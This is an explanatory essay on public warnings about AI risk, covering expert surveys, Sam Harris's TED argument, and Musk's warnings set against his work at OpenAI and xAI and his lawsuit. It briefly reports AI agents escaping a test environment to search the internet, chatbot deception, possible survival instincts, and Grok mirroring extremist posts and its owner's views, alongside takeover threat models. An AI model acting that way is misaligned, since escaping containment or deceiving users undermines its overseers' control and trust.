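| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
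| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The paper's headline figures come from the bottom row, which is the least informative. Just over two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised, and the AGI group alone made up 42 per cent. Its members believe in pursuing general AI directly, so they were bound to expect it sooner. Bostrom was also collecting the results for his own book.

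The most-cited authors are a fairer test, but only 29 of them replied, and sceptics may have ignored the email. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more replies, too few to tell whether sceptics were underrepresented. They wrote that they were measuring opinion and that nobody should treat the results as well-founded predictions.

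Even so, the 29 on average put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8 per cent and of a bad outcome of any kind at 21 per cent, supposing that human-level AI arrives at all. They put the chance of a good outcome at 60 per cent. A few very worried people may have raised the averages for the bad outcomes. The famous warners sounded gloomier than the field's leading scientists, but the scientists did not dismiss the danger. Ng's "hundreds of years" also looks unusual beside this group's estimate of an even chance of human-level AI by 2050.

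Etzioni thought the questionnaire was misleading and ran his own in 2016, asking fellows of the main professional society for AI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent thought it would take longer, and 25 per cent said never. *MIT Technology Review* published the results under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat, but Etzioni had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. The most common answer, more than 25 years, also fits the most-cited authors' answers quite well.

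The worry was much older than the famous warnings. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### Was the press full of killer robots?

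*An Industry-Led Debate*, a study by Brennen and Nielsen for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles covered new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, including running shoes and sex robots. A third of the sources came from companies, almost twice the share from universities, and these company sources were mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

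The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Musk. That is a remarkable share for one person, but those articles were not necessarily about his warnings, because he also headed a company selling cars with automated driving. The study began three years after the January letter, so it can't show what coverage was like in 2015, but its findings make it unlikely that fear dominated the news by 2018. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that a review of 30 studies from various countries found mostly positive coverage that treated AI as a business story.

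A University of Nottingham search of English-language news shows that articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk" rose markedly only from about 2017. The search may understate early coverage, because few headline writers in 2014 used that philosophical term for what Hawking called the end of the human race.

### Money and embarrassment

The clearest benefit of the early warnings is Musk's grant money, though the headlines probably had little to do with it. Musk already sat on FLI's advisory board and had read Bostrom, and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Jaan Tallinn had helped to pay for the conference before there was any letter to report. The money came through people who knew each other, and fame may have helped bring them together.

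Most of the evidence that the warnings embarrassed researchers comes from researchers themselves. Selman and Krakovna said so at the time. Nielsen reports that many computer scientists complain in private about coverage obsessed with "killer robots", and recalls that Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called reporting on AI "sensationalised crap". These complaints are plentiful and surely sincere, but the people making them may remember a few sensational stories better than many routine ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether the headlines discouraged scientists from working on AI safety.

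Selman's own position suggests a milder effect. He thought "a few people" should work on runaway AI, much as a few theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of some cosmic catastrophe, but he did not want the public to think the rest of the field spent its time on it.

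## What is Sam Harris's argument for worrying about AI?

In June 2016 Sam Harris told a TED audience that people were not nearly worried enough about runaway machines. Selman, by contrast, wanted the public to spend less time thinking about them.

Harris is an American writer and podcaster with a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles, but no background in AI research. He became famous in 2004 with *The End of Faith*, a bestselling attack on religion, and commentators later counted him among the "Four Horsemen" of the New Atheism. Since 2013 he has hosted a podcast, now titled *Making Sense*, on subjects from free will to terrorism.

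Some people trusted Harris on AI because they already trusted him on other subjects. *Ted Talk*, an article on the gaming site Player.One, introduced his argument with the writer's account of how Harris had eased their fear that a secular world must lack meaning.

### The talk, step by step

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris began by saying that a coming famine would horrify his listeners, but that "death by science fiction" was fun to think about. He admitted that he could not summon the right emotion either. He then asked them to imagine two doors. Behind one, people permanently stop improving computers, which he thought would take a disaster such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Behind the other, people keep improving them until the machines are more intelligent than humans and begin to improve themselves, as I. J. Good had foreseen.

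Harris said that anyone who doubted that superintelligent AI was possible, or that it was coming, had to find something wrong with one of three assumptions. With the later steps written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.
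4. So people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
5. Those machines may have goals that differ from ours, and they will be so competent that even a slight difference could be disastrous.
6. So those machines could destroy us.

Harris called only the first three lines assumptions. They support the claim that superhuman machines will arrive, but someone can accept all three and still expect the machines to be harmless. The danger depends on the fifth line, about goals, which Harris illustrated but did not list among the things a doubter has to reject. Yet he opened by saying he found it very difficult to see how progress in AI would not destroy people or "inspire us to destroy ourselves".

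Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, shows that the gap is real. He has argued that something like artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, may already exist. Yet when he spoke to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he put the risk of extinction by AI on a par with the chance that "aliens might land tomorrow".

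### Will machines overtake people?

Harris cites the human brain, which is made of atoms, as evidence that matter can think. The philosopher John Searle had long objected that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. Harris did not discuss Searle, but he said that the danger was the same whether or not the machines were conscious. That adequately answers the objection, since a chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding chess.

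The brain proves that one arrangement of matter can produce general intelligence, but engineers might still fail to find another, which leaves a smaller gap in the argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, thinks the material makes no difference. In his interview with Gabrieli Buchet of MIT, he started from the origins of life rather than today's chatbots. If he is right, nothing about silicon rules out general intelligence, though engineers would still have to work out how to build it.

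Harris also claimed that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". This is mathematically wrong, since a machine that closes half of the remaining gap with human ability every year would improve forever and never catch up. His argument also needs progress not to level off below human ability. That is plausible, since chess programs passed the best human players without levelling off, but it is a claim about engineering that his three assumptions don't include.

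Another objection to the assumption that people will keep developing AI is that they could decide to stop. Harris considered only catastrophes as reasons for stopping, and compared AI progress to a moving train, saying "there's no brake to pull". Governments have held back from some technologies, such as the cloning of human babies, though few of those promised as much money or military power as AI does. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people could stop. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses how the United States, China and other countries could cooperate to stop superintelligent AI. Harris was probably right that people want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer too much to stop without deliberately choosing to. But calling superintelligent AI inevitable discourages people from trying to prevent it and gives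 companies an excuse to build it first.

Harris argued that humans are far from the peak of intelligence. He drew a line with a chicken on it, then ordinary people, then the mathematician John von Neumann, and said the line very likely continues much further. Sceptics such as Kevin Kelly reply that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single line to continue along. Harris's argument about speed does not depend on such a line. He asked his audience to imagine a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week.

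The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years, but the assumption behind it is doubtful. A circuit that switches a million times faster does not necessarily think a million times faster, because a single thought may take it many more steps. Some work is also limited by how fast things happen in the physical world, as in a drug trial. However, the argument holds even with a much smaller speedup. At a hundred times human speed, the machine would do almost two years of work every week.

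### Ants and the missing premise

Harris spent about a minute of his fourteen-minute talk on why such a machine might harm people. He dismissed the idea of malicious robots and compared our position to that of ants. We do not hate ants and sometimes step over them, but when they are in the way of a building "we annihilate them without a qualm". Hawking had used an anthill to make the same point a year earlier.

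The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a dangerous machine would have to hate us. It is much weaker as evidence that machines will have goals that conflict with ours, because engineers design AI systems and can test them before release, whereas ants did not design people. Ants are also thriving as a group, since builders destroy only the nests in their way, so the comparison fits a loss of control better than extinction.

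Harris added that "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right". That depends on how quickly the machines improve. Engineers will have many chances to find and correct bad goals in weaker systems if the machines improve over years, but not if a machine rewrites itself within days. Harris assumed rapid improvement without arguing for it.

Specialists have since supplied more of the missing premise. Soares's central claim, which he discussed with Greenberg (2025) in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, is that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them, so they do not choose a system's drives and may not know what those drives are. Together with Omohundro's point about survival and resources, this gives a reason to expect conflict without malice, but it doesn't show how large the conflict would be. A system trained on human writing might end up with goals close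 enough to ours that the conflict would be small. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) also asked his guest Steven Pinker, who is unconvinced by the warnings, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power at all.

By 2026, there had also been an incident in which AI agents left the closed environment meant for a test and worked together to look for solutions on the internet. When Mounk raised it with Kaplan, Kaplan was not alarmed and blamed the fear of extinction on films. Films may well explain why the fear is so common, but that has no bearing on whether it is justified. The incident is decent evidence that systems will pursue a goal by means their makers did not intend, but weak evidence about extinction, since the goal was only to do well on a test.

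Harris also argued that the first superintelligence could lead to disaster even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. It could do most human work, and under present arrangements "a few trillionaires" might prosper while everyone else was left to starve. It could also wage war. Harris assumed it would work a million times faster than people, so a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years of work, and even a rumour of success might push a rival country into attacking first. This argument relies on premises about politics, which most listeners can judge better than claims about a machine's goals.

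### "Fifty years is not what it used to be"

Harris was most scornful of researchers who said that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. He quoted Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars without naming him, and called it the Silicon Valley version of "don't worry your pretty little head about it". He said the date was irrelevant because nobody knows how long it will take to make such a machine safe. He showed the audience 50 years laid out in months. He also borrowed the alien message that Russell and Hawking had used in The Independent, setting the arrival 50 years away.

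Harris's reply is a good argument against complacency, because a problem that takes sixty years to solve is already urgent if the deadline is fifty years away. But he went too far in calling the date "a total non sequitur". Ng had said that he could not yet see how to work productively on the problem, and whether that is possible depends heavily on whether the machines are five years away or three hundred. Harris also doesn't know how long the safety work will take, and it might turn out to be quick.

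Kaplan and Russell both compare AI to aliens, but they disagree about whether there is evidence that the aliens are coming. In Russell's version, the aliens have sent a message. Kaplan sees no message and therefore no reason to prepare.

Harris also rejected the reassurance that people would merge with the machines by putting AI into their own brains. He joked that usually "one's safety concerns about a technology have to be pretty much worked out" before implanting it, and he thought building superintelligence alone would be easier than finishing the neuroscience needed for a merger. Musk founded a brain-implant company, Neuralink, in the same year, partly in the hope of such a merger.

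### From specialists to listeners

Harris ended the talk without offering a solution, but he called for something like a Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, to work out how to avoid an arms race and keep AI in line with human interests. The Future of Life Institute helped spread the talk by publishing a summary, *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), which listed the three assumptions.

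Harris's talk has about 6.2 million views on TED's website and about 3.7 million on YouTube. These counts may overlap, and neither measures how many people watched to the end. TED's count had already passed 5 million by January 2020, so most of its views came before ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic.

The podcast probably reached fewer people but went into far more depth. Between 2016 and 2019 Harris interviewed Russell, Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, often for an hour or more, so listeners could judge for themselves the reasoning of the people whose ideas he had condensed. As a guest on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said the world's one fundamental problem was communication, by which he meant getting people to agree on a shared view of reality.

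Harris's podcast carries no advertisements, so he doesn't have to please sponsors. But he says in his standard introduction that non-subscribers hear only the first part of each conversation, which can cut an argument short. In *Can We Survive AI?*, Harris (2025) spoke with Yudkowsky and Soares about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His page lists ways to avoid a catastrophe near the end of the topics, and the free version lasts 36 minutes, so people who didn't pay may have heard the reasons to worry but not the possible solutions.

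That conversation, from September 2025, dealt more directly with the technology than the talk had. It covered deception by existing chatbots, the harm that current systems were already doing, and whether an AI might develop survival instincts. Harris's guests think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, which is a stronger claim than his premises support. Harris, who earlier said that there is no brake on AI development, now gives airtime to people who want one, though he may not share their certainty.

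Harris has also kept returning to the subject. *The Last Invention* (Harris, 2025) previewed a series by the journalists Andy Mills and Gregory Warner on the dispute between people who want to speed AI up and those who want to regulate or halt it. *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (Harris, 2026) is a conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill about AI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and counts AI safety among its causes. Harris has pledged at least a tenth of his app's profits to charities that the movement considers effective. He has no known shares in AI companies, but he has ties to the people whose warnings he passes on.

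### The break with Musk

Harris and Musk met around 2008, when Musk was struggling to pay Tesla's staff, according to The Daily Beast's *Podcaster Reveals the Spicy Details of His Falling-Out With Elon Musk*. Their friendship ended over Covid-19. In March 2020 Musk tweeted that "the coronavirus panic is dumb". In a private message quoted by Prospect, Harris told him that "much of the world looks to you as an authority on all things technical" and warned that the United States would soon look like Italy.

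Musk bet Harris $1 million that the United States would not see 35,000 cases, according to *Elon Musk bet me $1 million the U.S. would not see 35,000* (Nolan, 2025). A few weeks later, the country had well over half a million cases and 35,000 deaths. Harris reminded Musk of the bet and never heard back. This is Harris's account, which he published in January 2025.

Mediaite's *Sam Harris Says Elon Musk Reneged on $1 Million Bet* quotes Harris as saying that, of all the remarkable people he had met, Musk was the most likely to remain a "world-historical figure", "despite his best efforts to become ...". Harris blamed Twitter for much of the change in Musk. He later told the Bulwark podcast that Musk was spreading "obvious lies and conspiracy theories" to 200 million followers, according to The Daily Beast's *Former Pal Claims Elon Musk Is Battling Tweet Addiction*. He also criticized other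 technology billionaires after several sat in the front rows at Donald Trump's inauguration, a subject he discussed with the journalist Kara Swisher in *Sam Harris on Silicon Valley’s Slide into Techno-Authoritarianism*.

These reported complaints concern Musk's character, his politics and what he said about a virus. They don't cover his warnings about AI, which is understandable, since Harris gives much the same warning. But Harris's private message identified a problem that affects AI too. People treated Musk as an authority on everything technical, and that helped the early warnings about AI as much as it later helped bad information about Covid. The argument in Harris's talk doesn't depend on Musk's authority, so the quarrel doesn't weaken it. Anyone who began to worry about AI only because Musk was worried has more reason to reconsider, because the Covid bet tested his confidence on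 a technical subject outside his field, and he was wrong by a wide margin.

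## What has Elon Musk warned about AI, and what has he done?

Musk was an outsider on Covid, but he has been involved in AI for as long as he has been warning about it. He invested in an AI laboratory before his first famous remark about AI, helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. People can therefore judge his warnings against his actions as well as his reasoning, while Hawking and Harris gave them little besides reasoning to judge.

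### The demon and the ten million dollars

In August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, adding that the man with the pentagram and holy water in such stories is always sure he can control the demon. He also thought there should perhaps be national or international regulatory oversight to keep people from doing something very foolish.

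The technology site TechRadar was still using Musk's demon line as a quote of the day in July 2026. Afifi-Sabet (2026) noted in the article, *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon*, that many scientists and executives liken AI to a higher power. The demon suggests malice, but the specialists' argument does not depend on AI being malicious. The overconfident summoner fits their argument better, because they also expect AI's builders to overestimate their control.

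By then Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in January 2014. He told CNBC that June that he had invested to keep an eye on the field rather than to make a return.

His gift to FLI matches his warnings more closely than anything else he has done. He promised the $10 million in January 2015. That July, FLI awarded about $7 million, part of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Russell received a grant to study how machines might learn what people value. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went towards a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy led by Bostrom. Musk got no product or shares in return, and few other people were funding such work in 2015.

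### OpenAI and the race argument

Before the end of that year, Musk had gone from funding safety research to building AI. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that he later testified he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), he had realised that his close friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was not worried enough about the risks.

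In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This is the race argument, the claim that since powerful AI will be built anyway, cautious people should build it first. It holds only if nobody can stop the technology and the newcomer really is more careful. Each newcomer also gives other developers a reason to hurry.

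OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion. They intended to share its research widely so that no single company or person would control advanced AI. Bostrom doubted the plan, telling *Wired* that you would not want to give everyone a button that could do terrible things to the world. The founders had similar doubts in private. In January 2016 the scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, when Musk was accusing the company of abandoning openness.

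By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's own work on AI might give him a conflict of interest. In emails from 2017, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the company, though he expected that to change quickly. Sutskever, writing for himself and co-founder Greg Brockman, objected that the structure could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI, when they had set up OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Brockman later told the jury that Musk "said people needed to know he was in charge".

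Musk was providing most of OpenAI's money, and founders who do that commonly ask for control. But he had justified OpenAI as a safeguard against one company or one man deciding what happened to everyone, and his colleagues applied the same reasoning to him.

### Regulation, a pause and a second company

In July 2017, while the quarrel over control was growing, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said governments usually regulate an industry after people have been hurt, which would be too late with AI. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that a businessman wanted rules before anyone knew exactly what they were for. Musk replied, sensibly, that a regulator should first find out what companies were doing and then write the rules.

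Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. On 22 March, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and Musk was among its most prominent signatories. He announced xAI publicly in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. Critics immediately pointed out that a six-month pause would have suited a company that had not yet trained a model. Musk may also have expected other companies to ignore the letter and started xAI to prepare for that. The dates don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that he started xAI without waiting to see whether the letter worked.

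Musk's support for SB 1047, a California bill, is better evidence that he meant what he said about regulation. The bill would have required developers spending more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August 2024 Musk wrote on X that this was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

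The bill would have covered xAI, which was already running a very large data centre in Memphis, so Musk was supporting rules that would burden his own company. It would also have burdened his competitors, and a company that is behind has less to lose from rules that slow everybody. Still, other companies that were behind, such as Meta, lobbied against the bill. Musk has been less welcoming to some other rules. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, although that law concerns copyright and transparency more than catastrophic risk.

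### "Game on"

In 2025 Musk wrote that he had resisted AI for too long, and that it was now "game on". When xAI launched its model Grok 4 that July, he told viewers that AI would most likely be good for humanity. Even if it was not, he said, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He could say this and still believe AI is dangerous, but it is a strange remark from someone who had asked governors to act before it was too late.

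On 8 July 2025, the day before the launch, the version of Grok that answers users on X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and traced the fault to a change, active for about 16 hours, in the code around the model. The change added instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was replying to. Some of those posts were extremist, and Grok copied them. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

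This was a small matter compared with human extinction, but it illustrates the alignment problem fairly well. xAI wanted a candid chatbot, wrote instructions that only approximated candour, and got behaviour it did not intend. Musk, who owned the company, had been warning about this kind of mistake for eleven years.

Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a contested subject, such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model could identify xAI as its maker and was aligning its answers with the company. xAI then changed the model's instructions. In 2017, Sutskever had worried about one man controlling AGI. Grok 4 was far from that, but Musk's opinions had entered a product used by millions, apparently without anyone planning it.

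A longer scandal started in late December 2025, when X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. The bot posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued unsuccessfully, used a sample to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. xAI first restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers, and later stopped the bot from putting real people in revealing clothing.

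Musk said in January 2026 that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. This does not contradict the estimate, because the group counted sexualised images, not only naked ones. The estimate has weaknesses, since the group extrapolated from a sample and had a history with the company. But nobody seriously disputed that Grok had been undressing strangers on request, or that xAI had released the feature without a safeguard it was able to add within weeks.

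Independent assessments have also rated xAI's safety practice poorly. In FLI's AI Safety Index, outside experts grade AI companies. xAI got a D in both 2025 editions, while Anthropic got a C+ in both and OpenAI a C and then a C+. FLI had accepted Musk's money and had him as an adviser, so any bias should have helped him. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored xAI's risk management in 2025 at 18 per cent, roughly half the figure for Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither organisation thought any company was doing well. xAI also released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish with a new model, and produced one only weeks later. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called the company's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". He worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a report.

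In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, bringing Musk's chatbot, social network and rockets into one company, which hopes to put data centres in orbit. SpaceX has since rented computing power to Anthropic, so Musk earns money when a competitor trains and runs its models, whichever laboratory is ahead. The deal speeds up the competition, though it could be defended on the grounds that Anthropic has better safety grades than xAI.

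### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in the spring of 2026. He had first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later (SiliconANGLE, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*, 2026). His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but Fortune (2026) reported that only two remained when the trial began, after he dropped his fraud allegations just before it. Musk alleged a breach of charitable trust, meaning that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity's assets away from its purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited from it. He also accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, of helping them.

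He wanted the court to remove both men, unwind the for-profit company and order the defendants to pay OpenAI's charitable arm. Fortune put the sum at up to $134 billion, and Michigan Public at up to $150 billion. Musk would not have received any of it, which counts in his favour. But a win would have badly damaged OpenAI, xAI's most important competitor, just as both businesses were preparing to sell shares to the public.

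The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April. Because Musk had spent the previous day attacking OpenAI's leaders on X, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, began by asking the parties to "control your propensity to use social media to make things worse", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

Musk told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He said he could have founded OpenAI as an ordinary company, like his others, but chose a nonprofit "for the public good". OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had supported a for-profit arm himself, that his $38 million came without conditions, and that he was suing because OpenAI had prospered without him. They also pointed out that he never delivered the $1 billion he promised, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

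According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, got Musk to confirm under cross-examination that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI are all run for profit, and that xAI had not released its latest models openly. Savitt also raised Musk's attempt in February 2025 to buy OpenAI's assets with a group of investors, which suggested that he would have run them as a business. Musk had a reasonable answer about the 2019 and 2021 investments. Those investors had agreed to a cap on their returns, which he thought was acceptable for a charity. Savitt asked why Musk had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI if nonprofit ownership mattered so much. Musk replied, "I did. I created OpenAI."

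AI Law Wiki notes that in another answer Musk appeared to admit that xAI had used OpenAI's models for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, and that he called this standard practice.

### The testimony the jury did not hear

Musk's only expert witness on AI was Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author from 2014. Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell's report on AI safety as unreliable. She refused most of that request but ruled that Russell could not give an opinion on how likely a catastrophe or human extinction was.

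On 30 April, before the jurors came in, the two sides argued about what the ruling covered. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. He said the judge had barred only numerical estimates. She answered that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, because the trial was about a charitable trust. Molo said it was ironic for OpenAI, which professes to care about AI safety, to keep the jury from hearing about the risk. "This is a real risk, we all could die," he said, a line TechRadar used as the title of its 2026 article. The judge told him she accepted that he believed this.

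Using his word, the judge said it was also ironic that his client, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same space", according to ABC News. Reporters recorded her words slightly differently, and NTD quoted her as saying "eviscerating", probably a mishearing of "creating". She added that some people did not want "to put the future of humanity in Mr Musk's hands", but that the court was not going to get into that.

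The judge's ruling only kept claims about AI's real-world threat out of one trial, though TechRadar summarised it as shutting those claims down. According to NTD, she said "There are risks, sure" and that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity. Her ruling was reasonable, because the probability of extinction could not help the jury decide whether Altman had broken a promise about a charity.

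The jury heard about extinction from Musk, who had testified that AI could "solve all of the diseases" but "could also kill everyone", but could not hear about it from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had spent decades on the subject. Russell, who took the stand on 4 May, spoke instead about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and people whose attachment to a chatbot had led them into psychosis. He also said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage, and that the winner-take-all struggle was a threat to humanity. Musk's side had called him, but this criticism applies to everyone in the race, including Musk. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) observed that the testimony did not answer the central legal question.

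### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years from when he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of.

The defence used one of Musk's own posts as evidence against him. In September 2020, after OpenAI licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, had Musk confirm that he was literal and said what he meant, then showed him the post. Musk answered that he had meant it at the time but that Altman had later reassured him.

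Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains from the court record that the jury's form asked about the time limit first and told jurors to skip the remaining questions if they found the claims late. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding that the claims were late and dismissed them.

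Both sides read more into the verdict than it contained. Savitt said that it confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors had not found that, and missing a deadline does not show that Musk was insincere. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that Musk wrote that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality", which was closer to the truth. But Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reported that he also said a "terrible activist Oakland judge" had handed out a licence to loot charities. Time limits exist because memories fade and people make plans, and OpenAI had raised billions of dollars while Musk waited.

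### Appeals, settlements and peer review

Musk's lawyers said the same day that they would appeal. DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal might be difficult, because when Musk knew is a question of fact, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

A party also usually has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing, and the judge had split this one in two, leaving claims about competition for later. On 19 May Musk's side asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first part. Mondaq, which followed the case into August, found that she had not done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

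The rest of the litigation has become a dispute between businesses. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors through exclusive deals, but the judge has expressed doubts because competition in AI is fierce. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate, MLex (2026) reported. Two weeks earlier, another judge had dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI stole its trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* (2026). In a separate Texas suit, X and the former xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, are suing over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones. Apple has settled, and OpenAI, the only remaining defendant, goes to trial in March 2027.

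In July 2026 Musk also proposed peer review between AI laboratories. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults in one another's work, but they also have reason to exaggerate those faults and copy the rest. Musk's own company had apparently trained on a competitor's output. A month later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. The companies resolved the dispute in December, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Since they had such difficulty agreeing on the use of a coding tool, peer review between laboratories would probably need an outside referee.

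### Did he build because warning had failed?

Musk and his defenders answer the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that he built AI companies because nobody had listened to his warnings, and that having a worried person at the frontier is better than having none. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018 that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that this had been futile. In June 2025 he told a gathering of young founders that he had dragged his feet until he realised AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

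The dates suggest that the failure of Musk's warnings could explain why he founded xAI, but not why he helped to found OpenAI. He helped to found OpenAI in 2015, sixteen months after his tweet about nukes and nineteen months before he spoke to the governors, and he could hardly have known by then that warnings would fail. He had much more reason to think so when he founded xAI in 2023, since he had been asking for regulation for nine years and the United States still had no law on advanced AI.

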